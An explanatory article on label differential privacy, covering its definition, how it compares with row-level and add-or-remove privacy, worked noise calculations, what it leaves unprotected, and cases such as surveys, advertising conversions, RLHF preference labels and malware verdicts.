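# Label differential privacy: protecting only the labels of a dataset

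## Differential privacy and the choice of neighbouring datasets

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition on computations that use data about people. A computation that meets it produces any given result with nearly the same probability whether or not one person's data is included, so someone who sees the result learns little about that person in particular. Statistical agencies use differential privacy to publish tables, technology companies use it to collect usage data, and researchers use it to train machine-learning models on sensitive records. Label differential privacy is a variant for machine learning that protects only the label column, which contains the values a model learns to predict, and treats the other columns as public.

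The table below holds five invented people.

| Person | Age | Sex | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 34 | F | 2011 | over 50,000 |
| Bilal | 51 | M | 2011 | up to 50,000 |
| Carol | 29 | F | 2045 | up to 50,000 |
| David | 62 | M | 2045 | over 50,000 |
| Elena | 45 | F | 2078 | over 50,000 |

In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives records that contain the right answer and produces a model that predicts the answer for new records. The columns the model takes as input are the features, and the value it predicts is the label. If a bank wants to predict income from the rest of this table, then age, sex and postcode are the features and income is the label. The names only tell the rows apart, and we assume the bank deletes them before anyone else sees the data.

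Deleting names protects little. A colleague who knows David's age and postcode can find his row and see his income. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recount how matching an "anonymised" dataset with public voter rolls identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts. Publishing only totals is not safe either. Three people in the table earn over 50,000, but only two do if we leave out David, the man aged 62. Although each total covers nearly everyone, the difference between them reveals that David earns over 50,000. Dwork and Roth call this a differencing attack. They add that refusing to answer suspicious pairs of questions may itself disclose something.

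### The definition

Exact answers make the differencing attack possible, so differential privacy requires some randomness in the answer. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, set out the original definition in a paper whose first version dates from 2006. Let M be a randomised algorithm, which the literature often calls a mechanism: it takes a dataset and draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

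Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For now, two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if one is a copy of the other with one record added or removed. The definition requires that, for any event an observer might look for in the output, such as "the published count is above 3", the probability of that event on D is at most e^ε times its probability on D′, plus δ. The condition holds with D and D′ in either order, so when δ = 0 the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. The definition makes no assumption about what the observer already knows.

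The parameter ε sits in an exponent, so its size is easy to misjudge. An output can be at most about 1.1 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times at ε = 1, and about 2,981 times at ε = 8. If an observer initially considers D and D′ equally likely, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the output can raise the observer's confidence in one of them to at most 52.5%, 73% and 99.97% respectively. These are worst-case limits, and a given algorithm may leak less, but a bound of 8 on its own rules out very little. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that practitioners typically choose ε below 1 for simple database statistics and relax this to 10 or less in deep learning.

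The original definition has δ = 0, but the version that allows a positive δ is now the most widely used. A positive δ lets some outputs violate the ratio bound altogether. For example, an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and withholds it otherwise, satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0, because adding or removing one record changes the probability of any event by at most δ. On a table of a million people, with δ = 1/100,000, it would expose about ten of them. Dwork and colleagues reject such a scheme as a "lottery"; for a meaningful guarantee, they want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that with the common mechanisms, a somewhat looser bound still holds where the stated one does not.

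Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning facts about a population and applying them to a person. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that a customer smokes may raise the premium. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that customer's record. The distinction between learning from a population and learning from one person's record matters a good deal for labels, because a trained model is meant to predict them.

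### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

The amount of randomness an answer needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that the computed value can change between neighbouring datasets. For example, adding or removing one person changes the number of people who earn over 50,000 by at most 1, so this count has a sensitivity of 1, however large the table.

The Laplace mechanism computes the true value and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. For a value with sensitivity Δ, the noise y has density

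h(y) = (ε / 2Δ) · exp(−ε|y| / Δ).

This gives ε-DP because moving the centre of the distribution by a distance d changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(εd/Δ). Between neighbours the centre moves by at most Δ, so the factor is at most e^ε. In the table, the true count is 3 with David and 2 without him. If ε = 1 and the mechanism publishes 3.4, the density at 3.4 is about 0.335 with David in the table and about 0.123 without him. The ratio is e ≈ 2.72, which equals the limit e^ε.

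For a count, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 at ε = 0.1, 1.4 at ε = 1 and 0.18 at ε = 8. The noise does not depend on the number of people, so at ε = 1 it would obscure a count over five people but be negligible in a count over a million.

### Facts that hold for every private algorithm

Three general properties make it possible to build large private systems from small private parts. Dwork and colleagues prove each property for δ = 0.

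Post-processing, meaning any further computation on a private output, keeps the same privacy guarantee as long as it does not use the private data again. The bank may therefore round 3.4 to 3, or replace a negative count with zero, without weakening the guarantee.

Privacy losses add up under composition. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish an ε-DP statistic, the two together are 2ε-DP for a patient of both hospitals. This holds even when an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. People call ε a budget because each successive analysis uses up some of it.

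Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several, in a weaker form. If one record has protection ε, a set of k records has protection kε, because the two datasets are k single-record changes apart and each change can multiply an output's probability by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.5, a household of four has a bound of ε = 2, which allows a probability ratio of up to 7.4. If δ is positive, the δ term also grows, faster than in proportion to k.

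The definition also does not specify who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted curator holds the true records and randomises only what they release. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it, so no one else sees the true values. The basic example is randomised response, an old survey technique in which people give a false answer with a set probability. Local protection is less accurate. For a yes-or-no question put to a million people at ε = 1, the estimate of the total has a standard deviation of about 960 under randomised response, against 1.4 under the central Laplace mechanism. This gap grows with the square root of the number of people.

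### What counts as a neighbour

The differential privacy inequality does not specify which datasets are neighbours. Dwork and colleagues describe differential privacy as a family of definitions, one for each choice of possible datasets and of a distance between them. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) make the choice of neighbours explicit in *Beyond Membership* by writing (ε, δ, ~)-DP, where ~ is the neighbouring relation. This relation determines what is protected. Whatever can differ between two neighbours is hard to infer from the output, but the output may reveal exactly what all neighbours have in common.

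Two datasets can be defined as neighbours if one is the other with a single record added or removed. A table with David's record and the same table without it are then neighbours, so differential privacy protects both his values and his presence in the table. Protecting his presence matters if the table lists, say, the patients of an addiction clinic. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term *unbounded differential privacy* for differential privacy with this neighbouring relation. "Unbounded" refers to the fact that neighbours have different sizes.

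Suppose instead that neighbours differ by the replacement of one record. David's row is replaced by any other row, so both tables have five rows. An observer may now know that David is in the table but still cannot learn much about what his row contains. NIST's *bounded differential privacy* uses this relation. It permits the release of the exact number of records without noise because neighbours always have the same number. Protecting a whole record, features and label together, is commonly called row-level DP, and replacement is the natural version of it to compare with label DP. Replacement also suits the local model, where the collector knows who took part and only the answers are secret.

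Sensitivity depends on the neighbouring relation. In a count of people by postcode, adding or removing a person changes one count by 1, while replacing a person can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, for a total change of 2. Because a replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, an algorithm that is (ε, δ)-DP for added or removed records is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-DP for replaced ones. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) notes that there is no conversion in the other direction. For example, publishing the exact number of records is perfectly private under replacement but violates ε-DP for every ε when neighbours may differ in size.

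The 2006 version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity* defined neighbouring datasets by replacing a record, and the journal version by adding or removing one. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) observes that work in the field often glosses over the choice, frequently without harm. It does cause harm when someone reads a guarantee for one relation as though it covered another. Most software libraries for private training compute ε for added or removed records. Pradhan and colleagues tested whether that guarantee holds against an attacker who knows that a person is in the data and wants to know what the record contains. The training method they studied limits each record's contribution to a parameter update to some length C, then adds noise. Removing a record changes the total by at most C, but replacing it with one that pushes in the opposite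 direction can change the total by as much as 2C. When they built such worst-case pairs of datasets and trained many models on each, the attacker could tell the two datasets apart more reliably than the ε for added or removed records allows, and about as well as the ε for replacement predicts. They also found violations of the add-or-remove bound on a fine-tuned image classifier, though weaker attacks on models trained from scratch stayed within it.

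One person often contributes many records. In a table of hospital visits, a guarantee for a single visit hides any one appointment, but group privacy gives a patient with forty visits a much weaker bound. At ε = 0.1 per visit, that patient's bound is only ε = 4, so the permitted ratio of output probabilities rises from 1.1 to 55. User-level definitions, such as those in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), address this by treating two datasets as neighbours when they differ by all the records of one user. The unit of protection can also lie between one record and one user. According to a list of deployments on the blog Ted is writing things, Apple collects some data from phones and computers under local DP with one user's data for one day as the unit, and uses ε = 16 to discover new words that people type. For ten days of the same person's typing,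 the general bound is ε = 160.

Neighbouring datasets can also be defined for data that does not come in rows, such as a friendship network, where people are nodes and friendships are edges. Two networks can be neighbours when they differ in one edge. This hides whether Anna and Bilal are friends, but it does not hide well that Anna has several hundred friends, because that fact depends on several hundred edges. Hiding everything about Anna's place in the network requires neighbours that differ in one node and all its edges, which can take much more noise. Among 1,000 people, removing one edge changes the total number of friendships by 1, but removing one person can change it by 999, so the Laplace mechanism needs up to 999 times as much noise for the same ε.

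A privacy guarantee must state its neighbouring relation as well as ε, since a smaller ε for a narrower relation need not mean more privacy. The doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* catalogues dozens of these relations. They range from "free lunch privacy", under which any two datasets are neighbours and the output can carry almost no information, to relations in which only one attribute, or one bit of it, changes in one record. Removing a pair of datasets from the relation removes a constraint on the algorithm, which may then need less noise, but it also removes some protection from the people in the data. Label differential privacy makes this trade by counting two datasets as neighbours only if they agree on every feature and differ in one person's label.

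## The definition: two datasets that differ in one label

Write a dataset of n records as D = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)), where xᵢ stands for all the features of person i and yᵢ for that person's label. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours for label DP if they have the same number of records, the same features in every position, and the same labels in every position but one. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-label differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

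Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) states the definition in this form for training algorithms, whose output is a trained model. The inequality is the same as in ordinary differential privacy, but each dataset has fewer neighbours. The bank's table has five label neighbours, one for each person whose income could switch between the two values. If ages run from 18 to 99 and the bank serves only the three postcodes shown, the same table has 4,915 neighbours under row-level DP, because each person's row could change to any of 983 others.

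In *Private Learning and Sanitization*, Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014) state the definition another way. They fix the feature columns and treat the labels as the algorithm's only input. The algorithm is label-private if it is then differentially private for every choice of features. The features act like part of the program, so the bank may count the people in each age group, sort them into clusters or print their postcodes without using any ε. It may also let the amount of noise depend on the features.

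Suppose an observer knows every feature in the table and, from David's age and postcode, thinks it 70% likely that he earns over 50,000. After the observer sees the output of an algorithm with label DP at ε = 1, that probability lies between 46% and 86%. The guarantee limits only this change, not the initial 70%. The calculation assumes that other people's incomes tell the observer nothing more about David's.

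### Central and local forms

In the central form, the inequality applies to whatever a trusted curator releases. In the local form, each person passes their label y through a randomiser R and sends only the result. R is ε-local label DP if, for any two labels y and y′ and any possible report s,

Pr[R(y) = s] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(y′) = s].

With two possible labels and ε = 1, for example, a person can report the true label with probability 73% and the other label with probability 27%, a ratio of e. The report also includes the person's features, unaltered. Because the features are public, the randomiser may also depend on them, as it does in the version in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

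The local form implies the central one with the same ε. Suppose each person randomises independently. The probability that the analyst receives a particular list of reports s₁, …, sₙ is then a product with one factor per person:

Pr[R(y₁) = s₁] × Pr[R(y₂) = s₂] × … × Pr[R(yₙ) = sₙ].

If only David's label changes, only his factor changes, by a ratio of at most e^ε. The whole list of reports is therefore ε-label DP. Training a model on the features and the reports is post-processing, so the model has the same guarantee. Zhao and colleagues state this result, as does *Enhancing Learning with Label Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation* (2024). The argument fails if the analyst later uses the true labels again, for instance to pick the most accurate of several models.

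Central label DP does not imply local label DP. A curator who adds Laplace noise to the number of people earning over 50,000 satisfies central label DP, but each person has given the curator their true income. A report that always equals the true label violates the local inequality for every ε.

In *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of local protocol. In a non-interactive protocol, each person randomises their label without seeing anyone else's report. In a fully interactive one, the analyst may choose each question based on earlier answers and may question the same person several times. The inequality must then hold for the complete transcript of questions and answers. Otherwise, an analyst could ask Anna for a fresh random report a hundred times and infer her label from the majority answer.

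### Where the definition comes from

*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) credits the formal introduction of label-only privacy to *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning* (Chaudhuri and Hsu, 2011), which calls it label-privacy. Chaudhuri and Hsu showed that when features come from a continuous distribution, no algorithm that protects whole records can learn from a finite number of examples for every such distribution, even if the classifiers are very simple. To get around this, they considered either assuming some prior knowledge of how the features are distributed or treating only the labels as sensitive.

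For the second approach, Chaudhuri and Hsu proved a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. They credited an upper bound to 2006 work by Chaudhuri and others, so the idea seems to be older than the 2011 paper. Ghazi and colleagues trace the practice of hiding one sensitive answer back to Warner, who proposed randomised response for surveys in 1965. They describe surveys in which people give their age and gender openly but want to hide their income.

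Beimel and colleagues kept the name *label privacy* in 2014. Ghazi and colleagues used *label differential privacy* when they applied the idea to deep learning in 2021, and Malek and colleagues adopted that term the same year.

### How label DP relates to row-level DP

Any algorithm that is (ε, δ)-DP for replaced records is also (ε, δ)-label DP. Changing only David's income is one way of replacing his row, so every pair of label neighbours is also a pair of row-level neighbours, and row-level DP requires the inequality for all such pairs.

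However, label DP does not imply row-level DP at any ε, even when the label DP guarantee has ε = 0. An algorithm that prints the age, sex and postcode columns exactly and ignores income prints the same text on any two label neighbours, so it satisfies label DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest setting. If we replace Anna's row with that of a woman aged 35, the original printout has probability 1 on the first table and probability 0 on the second. Row-level DP would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no ε can satisfy unless δ is 1.

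As ε-DP for added or removed records gives 2ε for a replaced record, it also gives label DP with 2ε.

Some algorithms, but not all, reach this factor-of-two limit. Suppose the bank publishes two counts, the people who earn over 50,000 and those who earn less, and adds independent Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each. Adding or removing a person changes one count by 1, so publishing the pair is ε-DP under the add-or-remove definition. But if David's income switches category, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, and the ratio of probabilities can reach e^(2ε). At ε = 1 that is 7.4 instead of 2.7. If the bank published only the first count, the ratio could reach only e^ε.

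Comparisons between methods often mix the two conventions. *RPWithPrior* (2026), a paper on predicting numerical labels, defines ordinary DP in terms of an added record and label DP in terms of a changed label. Ghazi and colleagues warn that their ε is not directly comparable with that of their private training baselines, because the baselines define ε for added or removed records. If both methods report ε = 1, the label-DP method limits the effect of a changed label to a factor of 2.7, while the baseline only guarantees a factor of 7.4. But the baseline also protects the features and the person's presence in the data, for which label DP gives no bound.

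Another form of label DP is modelled on adding and removing records. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) compares a record (x, y) with the same record after its label has been erased. To handle the missing label, the paper introduces a simulator, a second algorithm that sees x but not y and tries to imitate the training algorithm's output. The guarantee is that the real output and the imitation are hard to tell apart. Changing one label to another takes two steps, erasing the old label and adding the new one, so a guarantee of ε in this form gives 2ε for a changed label. Conversely, an algorithm with ordinary label DP at ε also satisfies this form at the same ε, because a simulator can fill the blank with a guess and run the algorithm.

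The table shows what each guarantee implies, with parameter ε and δ = 0, for three kinds of change to the data.

| Guarantee | One label changed | One record replaced | One record added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level DP (replacement) | ε | ε | no bound |
| DP for added or removed records | 2ε | 2ε | ε |
| Label DP | ε | no bound | no bound |
| Label DP with an erased label | 2ε | no bound | no bound |

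### A worked example: the mean income of one age group

Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 people, 200 of them in their thirties, with incomes between 0 and 200,000. A curator wants to publish the mean income of people in their thirties at ε = 1.

Under label DP, age is a feature, so the curator can treat the group's size as public. Changing one income changes the group's total by at most 200,000 and its mean by at most 200,000 / 200 = 1,000. This bound is the mean's sensitivity, and the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1,410.

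Under row-level DP, the sensitivity bound must hold for every possible dataset, including one with only one person in their thirties. Replacing that person with another of the same age could change the mean by the full 200,000. Noise added directly to the mean would need a standard deviation of about 283,000, larger than any possible income.

The usual remedy is to publish a noisy total and a noisy count and divide one by the other. If a 35-year-old who earns 200,000 is replaced by a 50-year-old, the total falls by 200,000 and the count by 1, so both need noise and must share the privacy budget. Suppose the curator uses ε = 0.5 for each and the true mean is 60,000. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 566,000, which contributes 2,830 to the error of the mean after division by 200. The noise in the count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people and contributes about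 850. Together they give an error of about 2,950, roughly twice the error under label DP. The curator could reduce this to 2,460 by using about 0.69 of the budget for the total.

Both errors are inversely proportional to the size of the group, so the ratio between them stays about the same for larger groups. In very small groups, the noise in the count can also make the quotient meaningless. With five people in their thirties and ε = 0.5 for the count, the published count would be negative about 4% of the time. Under label DP, the noise on the mean of five incomes would also be very large, with a standard deviation of about 57,000, but the curator would divide by the exact count.

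The choice between the central and local forms matters more here than whether we protect labels or whole records. If each of the 200 people adds Laplace noise to their own income before sending it, the noise must be scaled to the full income range of 200,000. The average of the 200 reports then has an error of 20,000, about fourteen times the error in the central form under the same label-DP guarantee.

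### What label DP leaves unprotected

Label neighbours always contain the same people, so an algorithm with label DP may reveal who is in the data. If the records come from an addiction clinic and the label is the outcome of treatment, the clinic could publish its full patient list without violating the definition. The definition also doesn't limit how much a model may change when a patient's record is removed.

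Label DP does not protect the features, even if they are sensitive. A model trained to diagnose skin conditions from photographs could reproduce a training photograph and still satisfy the definition. Only the column being predicted is protected, and that column can change from one task to the next. If a bank predicts income from age and postcode, income is the label. If it then uses the same table to predict who will repay a loan, income becomes a feature, and label DP for the second model allows the bank to publish it.

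A feature may also determine the label. Suppose the bank's table has a column for tax band. Anyone who sees a person's tax band can tell whether they earn over 50,000, yet label DP lets the bank publish that column even at ε = 0. Chua and colleagues stress that when the features determine the label, an adversary who has the features can identify the label exactly. When the relationship is weaker, the adversary can still guess the label better than chance, and label DP does not prevent this.

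Features calculated from labels are harder to spot. Suppose someone uses the table to calculate the exact average income in each postcode and adds it as a column. Anna and Bilal are the only people in postcode 2011, so Anna could work out Bilal's income from the average and her own. If Bilal's income changes, this column changes too. The two versions of the table then differ in their features, so they are not label neighbours, and the definition gives no bound on what the output reveals about the change.

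Beimel and colleagues considered label privacy reasonable when everyone knows who the individuals are but not their labels, but added that "in general, this is not a reasonable assumption". *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) raises the related objection that someone must examine how features and labels are correlated in the actual data to judge whether label DP is enough. Differential privacy was supposed to make such case-by-case judgements unnecessary. The tax-band column, for example, does not affect ε, so only a person who knows what the column means can notice the problem. The objection is weaker where the features are already public, since an observer could then make the same inference without the algorithm.

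### Several labels per person, and labels that depend on each other

The definition changes one label at a time, but a person may have many labels. In a dataset of film ratings, for example, each rating is a label. If each has a bound of ε = 0.1, group privacy gives a viewer's hundred ratings together a much weaker bound of ε = 10. A single rating keeps its bound of 0.1 if the viewer's other ratings are already known. The weaker bound applies to facts that depend on many ratings at once, such as whether the viewer likes horror films.

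User-level privacy can be restricted to labels, so that it protects all of a person's labels together. Two datasets are then neighbours if they have identical features and differ only in any number of one person's labels. If nobody has more than k labels, an algorithm with label DP at ε/k gives this protection at ε.

Suppose the 200 incomes in the earlier example are yearly figures, and one person may account for five of them. Changing all five moves the mean by up to 5,000 instead of 1,000, so the curator needs five times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 7,100. The curator could reduce k by keeping only one or two figures per person, but this discards data. Under label DP, if the column that identifies each person counts as a public feature, the curator can set k to the largest number of labels any person has. A curator who must protect whole records would have to fix a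 limit in advance or use some of the privacy budget to estimate one.

One person's label can also depend on another's. Suppose the label is whether someone has an infectious disease, and an observer knows that either all four members of a household have it or none do. These two possibilities differ in four labels, so the bound on how well the observer can tell them apart weakens from ε to 4ε. Malek and colleagues describe group privacy as a graceful weakening of the guarantee when inputs are correlated.

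For example, under randomised response with ε = 1, each member of the household reports the truth with probability 73%. If the observer starts at even odds, one report of "infected" raises the probability that the household has the disease to 73%. Four such reports raise it to 98%. The address column is a public feature, so the observer can tell which four reports belong together.

Labels reveal less about each other when they are less strongly related. Suppose two flatmates are each equally likely to be infected or not, their labels agree with probability 80%, and both report "infected" at ε = 1. The observer's confidence that the first flatmate is infected rises to 83%. It would be 73% if the labels were independent and 88% if they always agreed. The bound kε covers the worst case, and an observer usually learns less than that from k related labels.

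The bound is not useful for very large groups. If one outbreak affects the labels of a whole town of 10,000 people, the bound at ε = 1 is 10,000, which rules out nothing. The output then mostly reveals a fact about the town, and differential privacy is not meant to hide facts of that kind. In a household of four, however, a fact about the group is also a fact about each person in it.

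## Cases where only the label is sensitive

Label DP leaves the features and each person's presence in the data unprotected. It therefore suits a dataset only if the people who will see the output already know both, or could do no harm by learning them. The label must also be hard to infer from the features, since otherwise an observer who knows the features can work it out without seeing the output.

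Whether a dataset meets these conditions depends on the observer, because in practice a "public" feature is one that the observer already knows. Suppose a bank wants to hide customers' incomes from its own analysts, who work with ages and postcodes. A model with label DP can't reveal anything about those two columns that the analysts don't already have. If the bank then publishes the model, strangers might learn customers' ages and postcodes from it.

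*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) studies a more general definition in which any chosen columns may count as public. It bases that choice on privacy requirements, so a designer should not declare a column public just to make the model more accurate. It also warns that public features can identify people, as David's age and postcode do. This does little harm if income is the only secret in the row and is well protected, but a second sensitive column left unprotected would be exposed.

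One remedy is to leave the second sensitive column out of the model, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. Kalemaj and colleagues point out that the label can't be left out, because supervised learning needs it. They give two further reasons to single out labels. Labels influence the training objective more directly than any other column, so models are particularly prone to memorising them. An organisation can also delete the labels after training, whereas it needs features for every later prediction. These are good reasons to protect the label, but the other columns can still be sensitive.

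The table sets out the cases that follow.

| Case | Features | Label | Who has the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income survey | age, sex | income | the interviewer |
| Advertising | the advertisement, the website, sometimes a user profile | whether the user buys | the advertising network |
| Film ratings | the viewer and the film | the rating | the streaming service |
| Diagnosis | age, sex, race | whether the patient has the illness | the hospital |
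| Preference data | a prompt and two responses | which response a person prefers | the model's developer |
| Malware | properties of a file | an organisation's verdict | anyone with a copy of the file |

### Income in a survey

Surveys are the oldest case and probably the cleanest. Warner proposed randomised response because people refuse to answer embarrassing questions, or lie.

An interviewer sitting across from Anna can see her sex and roughly her age, and knows that she is taking part, so only her answer is unknown. The interviewer also can't infer her income from her age and sex, since many women of 34 earn more than 50,000 and many earn less. The survey therefore meets all the conditions with respect to the interviewer.

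Label differential privacy suits the survey less well as the questionnaire gets longer. If the questionnaire also asks for job title and employer, and Anna is a nurse in a public hospital with a published pay scale, a reader can look up her income to within a few thousand. Answers about religion or health would be sensitive in themselves, and a statistical office that published every row with only the incomes randomised would disclose them to everyone. If the office recruited people through a debt advice service, their presence in the file would also reveal something about their finances.

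### Purchases after an advertisement

In online advertising, an impression is one display of an advertisement to one person, and a conversion is the purchase or other useful action that may follow. The two events usually happen on different websites. Suppose an advertising network shows Anna an advertisement for a pregnancy test on a news site, and she then buys the test from an online pharmacy. The network knows about the impression, and the pharmacy knows about the purchase. The network wants to learn which impressions lead to purchases, but Anna may not want it to know what she bought.

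Malek and colleagues call this a prominent example of label-only privacy. They generalise it to any two parties where one holds public inputs and the other holds sensitive outcomes. The network recorded the impression itself, so it already knows the features and that Anna is in the data. The label is also hard to guess. If 1% of impressions lead to a purchase, the network starts with a 1% probability that Anna bought the test. Label DP at ε = 1 keeps that probability below 2.7%. At ε = 8 the bound is 97%, so a low starting probability does not make up for a large ε.

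Since the network is both the observer and the party that trains the model, the labels have to be protected before they reach it. For example, the pharmacy or Anna's browser could randomise each label. If the network received the true labels and trained under central label DP, Anna would be protected from people who see the model, but not from the network.

Papers differ on what the features contain, and this affects who else may see the model. In *LabelDP-Pro*, Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe features that consist of the product description, which they say people generally consider non-private. Malek and colleagues include the user's profile, which the network has but the public does not, and which may record years of browsing. Label DP would not justify publishing a model trained on such profiles, though a network could publish one trained on product descriptions with little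 worry.

Advertising data also contains many impressions per person, so protecting all of a person's labels together leaves little ε for each. With 50 impressions and a total ε of 1, each label gets an ε of only 0.02.

Browsers are well placed to apply the protection because a browser has access to both the impression and the purchase. In 2024, Ghazi, Huang and colleagues listed proposed measurement interfaces from Mozilla and Meta, from Google Chrome, and from Apple Safari that support training advertising models with label DP. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (2024) discusses Google's Privacy Sandbox and Apple's SKAN as examples of label aggregation, in which the network receives totals over groups of impressions. Both accounts date from 2024, so the interfaces that browsers support at the end of 2026 may differ.

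### Ratings, diagnoses and preferences

Ghazi and colleagues describe a case similar to advertising, in which a streaming service knows what its customers watch but their ratings are sensitive. Label DP suits this case if viewers randomise their ratings before sending them. Most services, however, collect the true ratings, so the ratings need protection from outsiders who see the recommendations. These outsiders do not know which films a viewer has watched. Label DP does not protect that list, which may be more revealing than the ratings.

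In medicine, the usual argument is that the features are less sensitive than the labels, which is a weaker claim than that observers already have them. Esfandiari, Mirrokni and colleagues (2021), in *Label differential privacy via clustering*, describe a hospital that wants a model to diagnose a rare illness from age, sex and race. Building a good model takes trial and error by skilled data scientists, so the hospital would benefit from sharing the training data with outside experts. Under label DP, it can give them the true features with noisy diagnoses, and they can experiment without using more of the privacy budget.

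Whether protecting only the diagnosis is acceptable depends on the hospital. Being on a large general hospital's patient list reveals little about a person, and age, sex and race reveal little about most rare illnesses. Zhao and colleagues extend the argument to clinical inputs, which they regard as less sensitive than the diagnosis. That is harder to accept, because a blood sugar reading can reveal diabetes to anyone who knows the threshold.

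A better fit is the university class that Tang, Nasr and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine Learning with Differentially Private Labels*. A survey asks the students whether they have been vaccinated. Some of their attributes are public, and classmates know who is in the class, so if the whole class answers, presence in the data reveals nothing. Tang and colleagues also mention users of a social network, with mental distress as the label. How well this example fits depends largely on which attributes the model uses. A user's age and city reveal little about distress, but a year of public posts may reveal a great deal.

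Preference data is a newer case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The choice is the label. A choice between two answers about abortion, for example, could reveal a labeller's politics. If the developer wrote the prompt and generated the responses, it already has the features, and if it hired the labellers, it knows who they are. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that some labellers may be unwilling or legally unable to share their raw choices. The paper therefore studies the local form of label DP.

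The case for protecting only the labels is weaker when the prompt comes from a user. If someone asks a chatbot about their own symptoms and then marks the better answer, the sensitive information is in the prompt, which is a feature, and label differential privacy doesn't protect features.

The features also predict the choice better for some pairs of responses than for others. Wu and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first response is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in quality between the two responses. If d = 0, the labeller is equally likely to choose either response, so an observer can't guess the choice better than chance. If d = 3, 95% of people choose the first response, so an observer who can judge quality will usually guess correctly. Label DP then mainly protects the few who chose the second.

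### Malware verdicts

Security organisations train malware detectors on files that analysts have marked as malicious or harmless. Researchers working on label DP do not seem to treat these verdicts as private labels, so this example is an illustration. It fits the general pattern that Malek and colleagues describe, with public inputs and sensitive outcomes.

Anyone who has a copy of a file can compute its features, such as its size, the system functions it calls and the frequency of each byte value. The label, which is the analysts' verdict on whether the file is malicious, may be confidential. A group that has written a spying tool already knows the file's features, but it would like to know whether analysts have discovered the tool, because it could then replace the tool before anyone acts on the discovery.

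Whether the file's presence in the dataset is a secret depends on where the file came from. If the organisation collects files from a public repository, everyone can assume it has them all. If it collected them from a client's computers, the presence of the spying tool shows that someone targeted that client, and label DP would not hide this.

A good detector can guess most verdicts, which limits what there is to protect. Suppose a public detector agrees with the organisation's analysts on 98% of files. If the detector calls a file malicious, an observer may start out 98% sure that the analysts did too. At ε = 1, the output can move this probability to somewhere between 94.7% and 99.3%, so the observer stays nearly certain. The verdicts that matter are those that differ from the detector's. If the detector calls the spying tool harmless, its developers may think it only 2% likely that the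 analysts have caught it. Label DP at ε = 1 keeps their probability below 5.3% even if the analysts have caught it.

Verdicts on files are harder to protect than people's incomes because an attacker can write new files. If the group submits 20 slightly different copies of its tool and the analysts give them all the same verdict, the bound on that common verdict weakens from ε to 20ε. The organisation could protect each set of near-identical files as a unit, but it would have to recognise the copies first.

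The other difficulty is that if customers can run the detector, the group can too, and can see whether it flags the group's tool. Label DP does not prevent this, because it limits only how much the analysts' verdict on that file affects the detector. The group may learn that its tool resembles known malware without learning whether an analyst has ever identified it. If the group only wants to evade the detector, it only needs to know about the resemblance, so protecting the verdict does not help the organisation.

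### Inference tasks and prediction tasks

Malek and colleagues distinguish inference tasks, where the features fully determine the label, from prediction tasks, where the features help but leave some uncertainty about the outcome. The Bayes classifier, the best possible predictor given the true data distribution, never errs in an inference task but sometimes errs in a prediction task. They are mostly concerned with prediction tasks, such as predicting purchases or incomes, where the outcome is not evident from the features or where people's choices deserve protection.

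Recognising objects in photographs is an inference task. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for label DP, consists of small images in ten categories, such as aeroplanes. If the images are public, anyone can see which ones show aeroplanes, so hiding the labels protects nothing. Malek and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 only because they are standard benchmarks. When they test what their models memorise, they mislabel some images so that no one can tell the label by looking at the picture.

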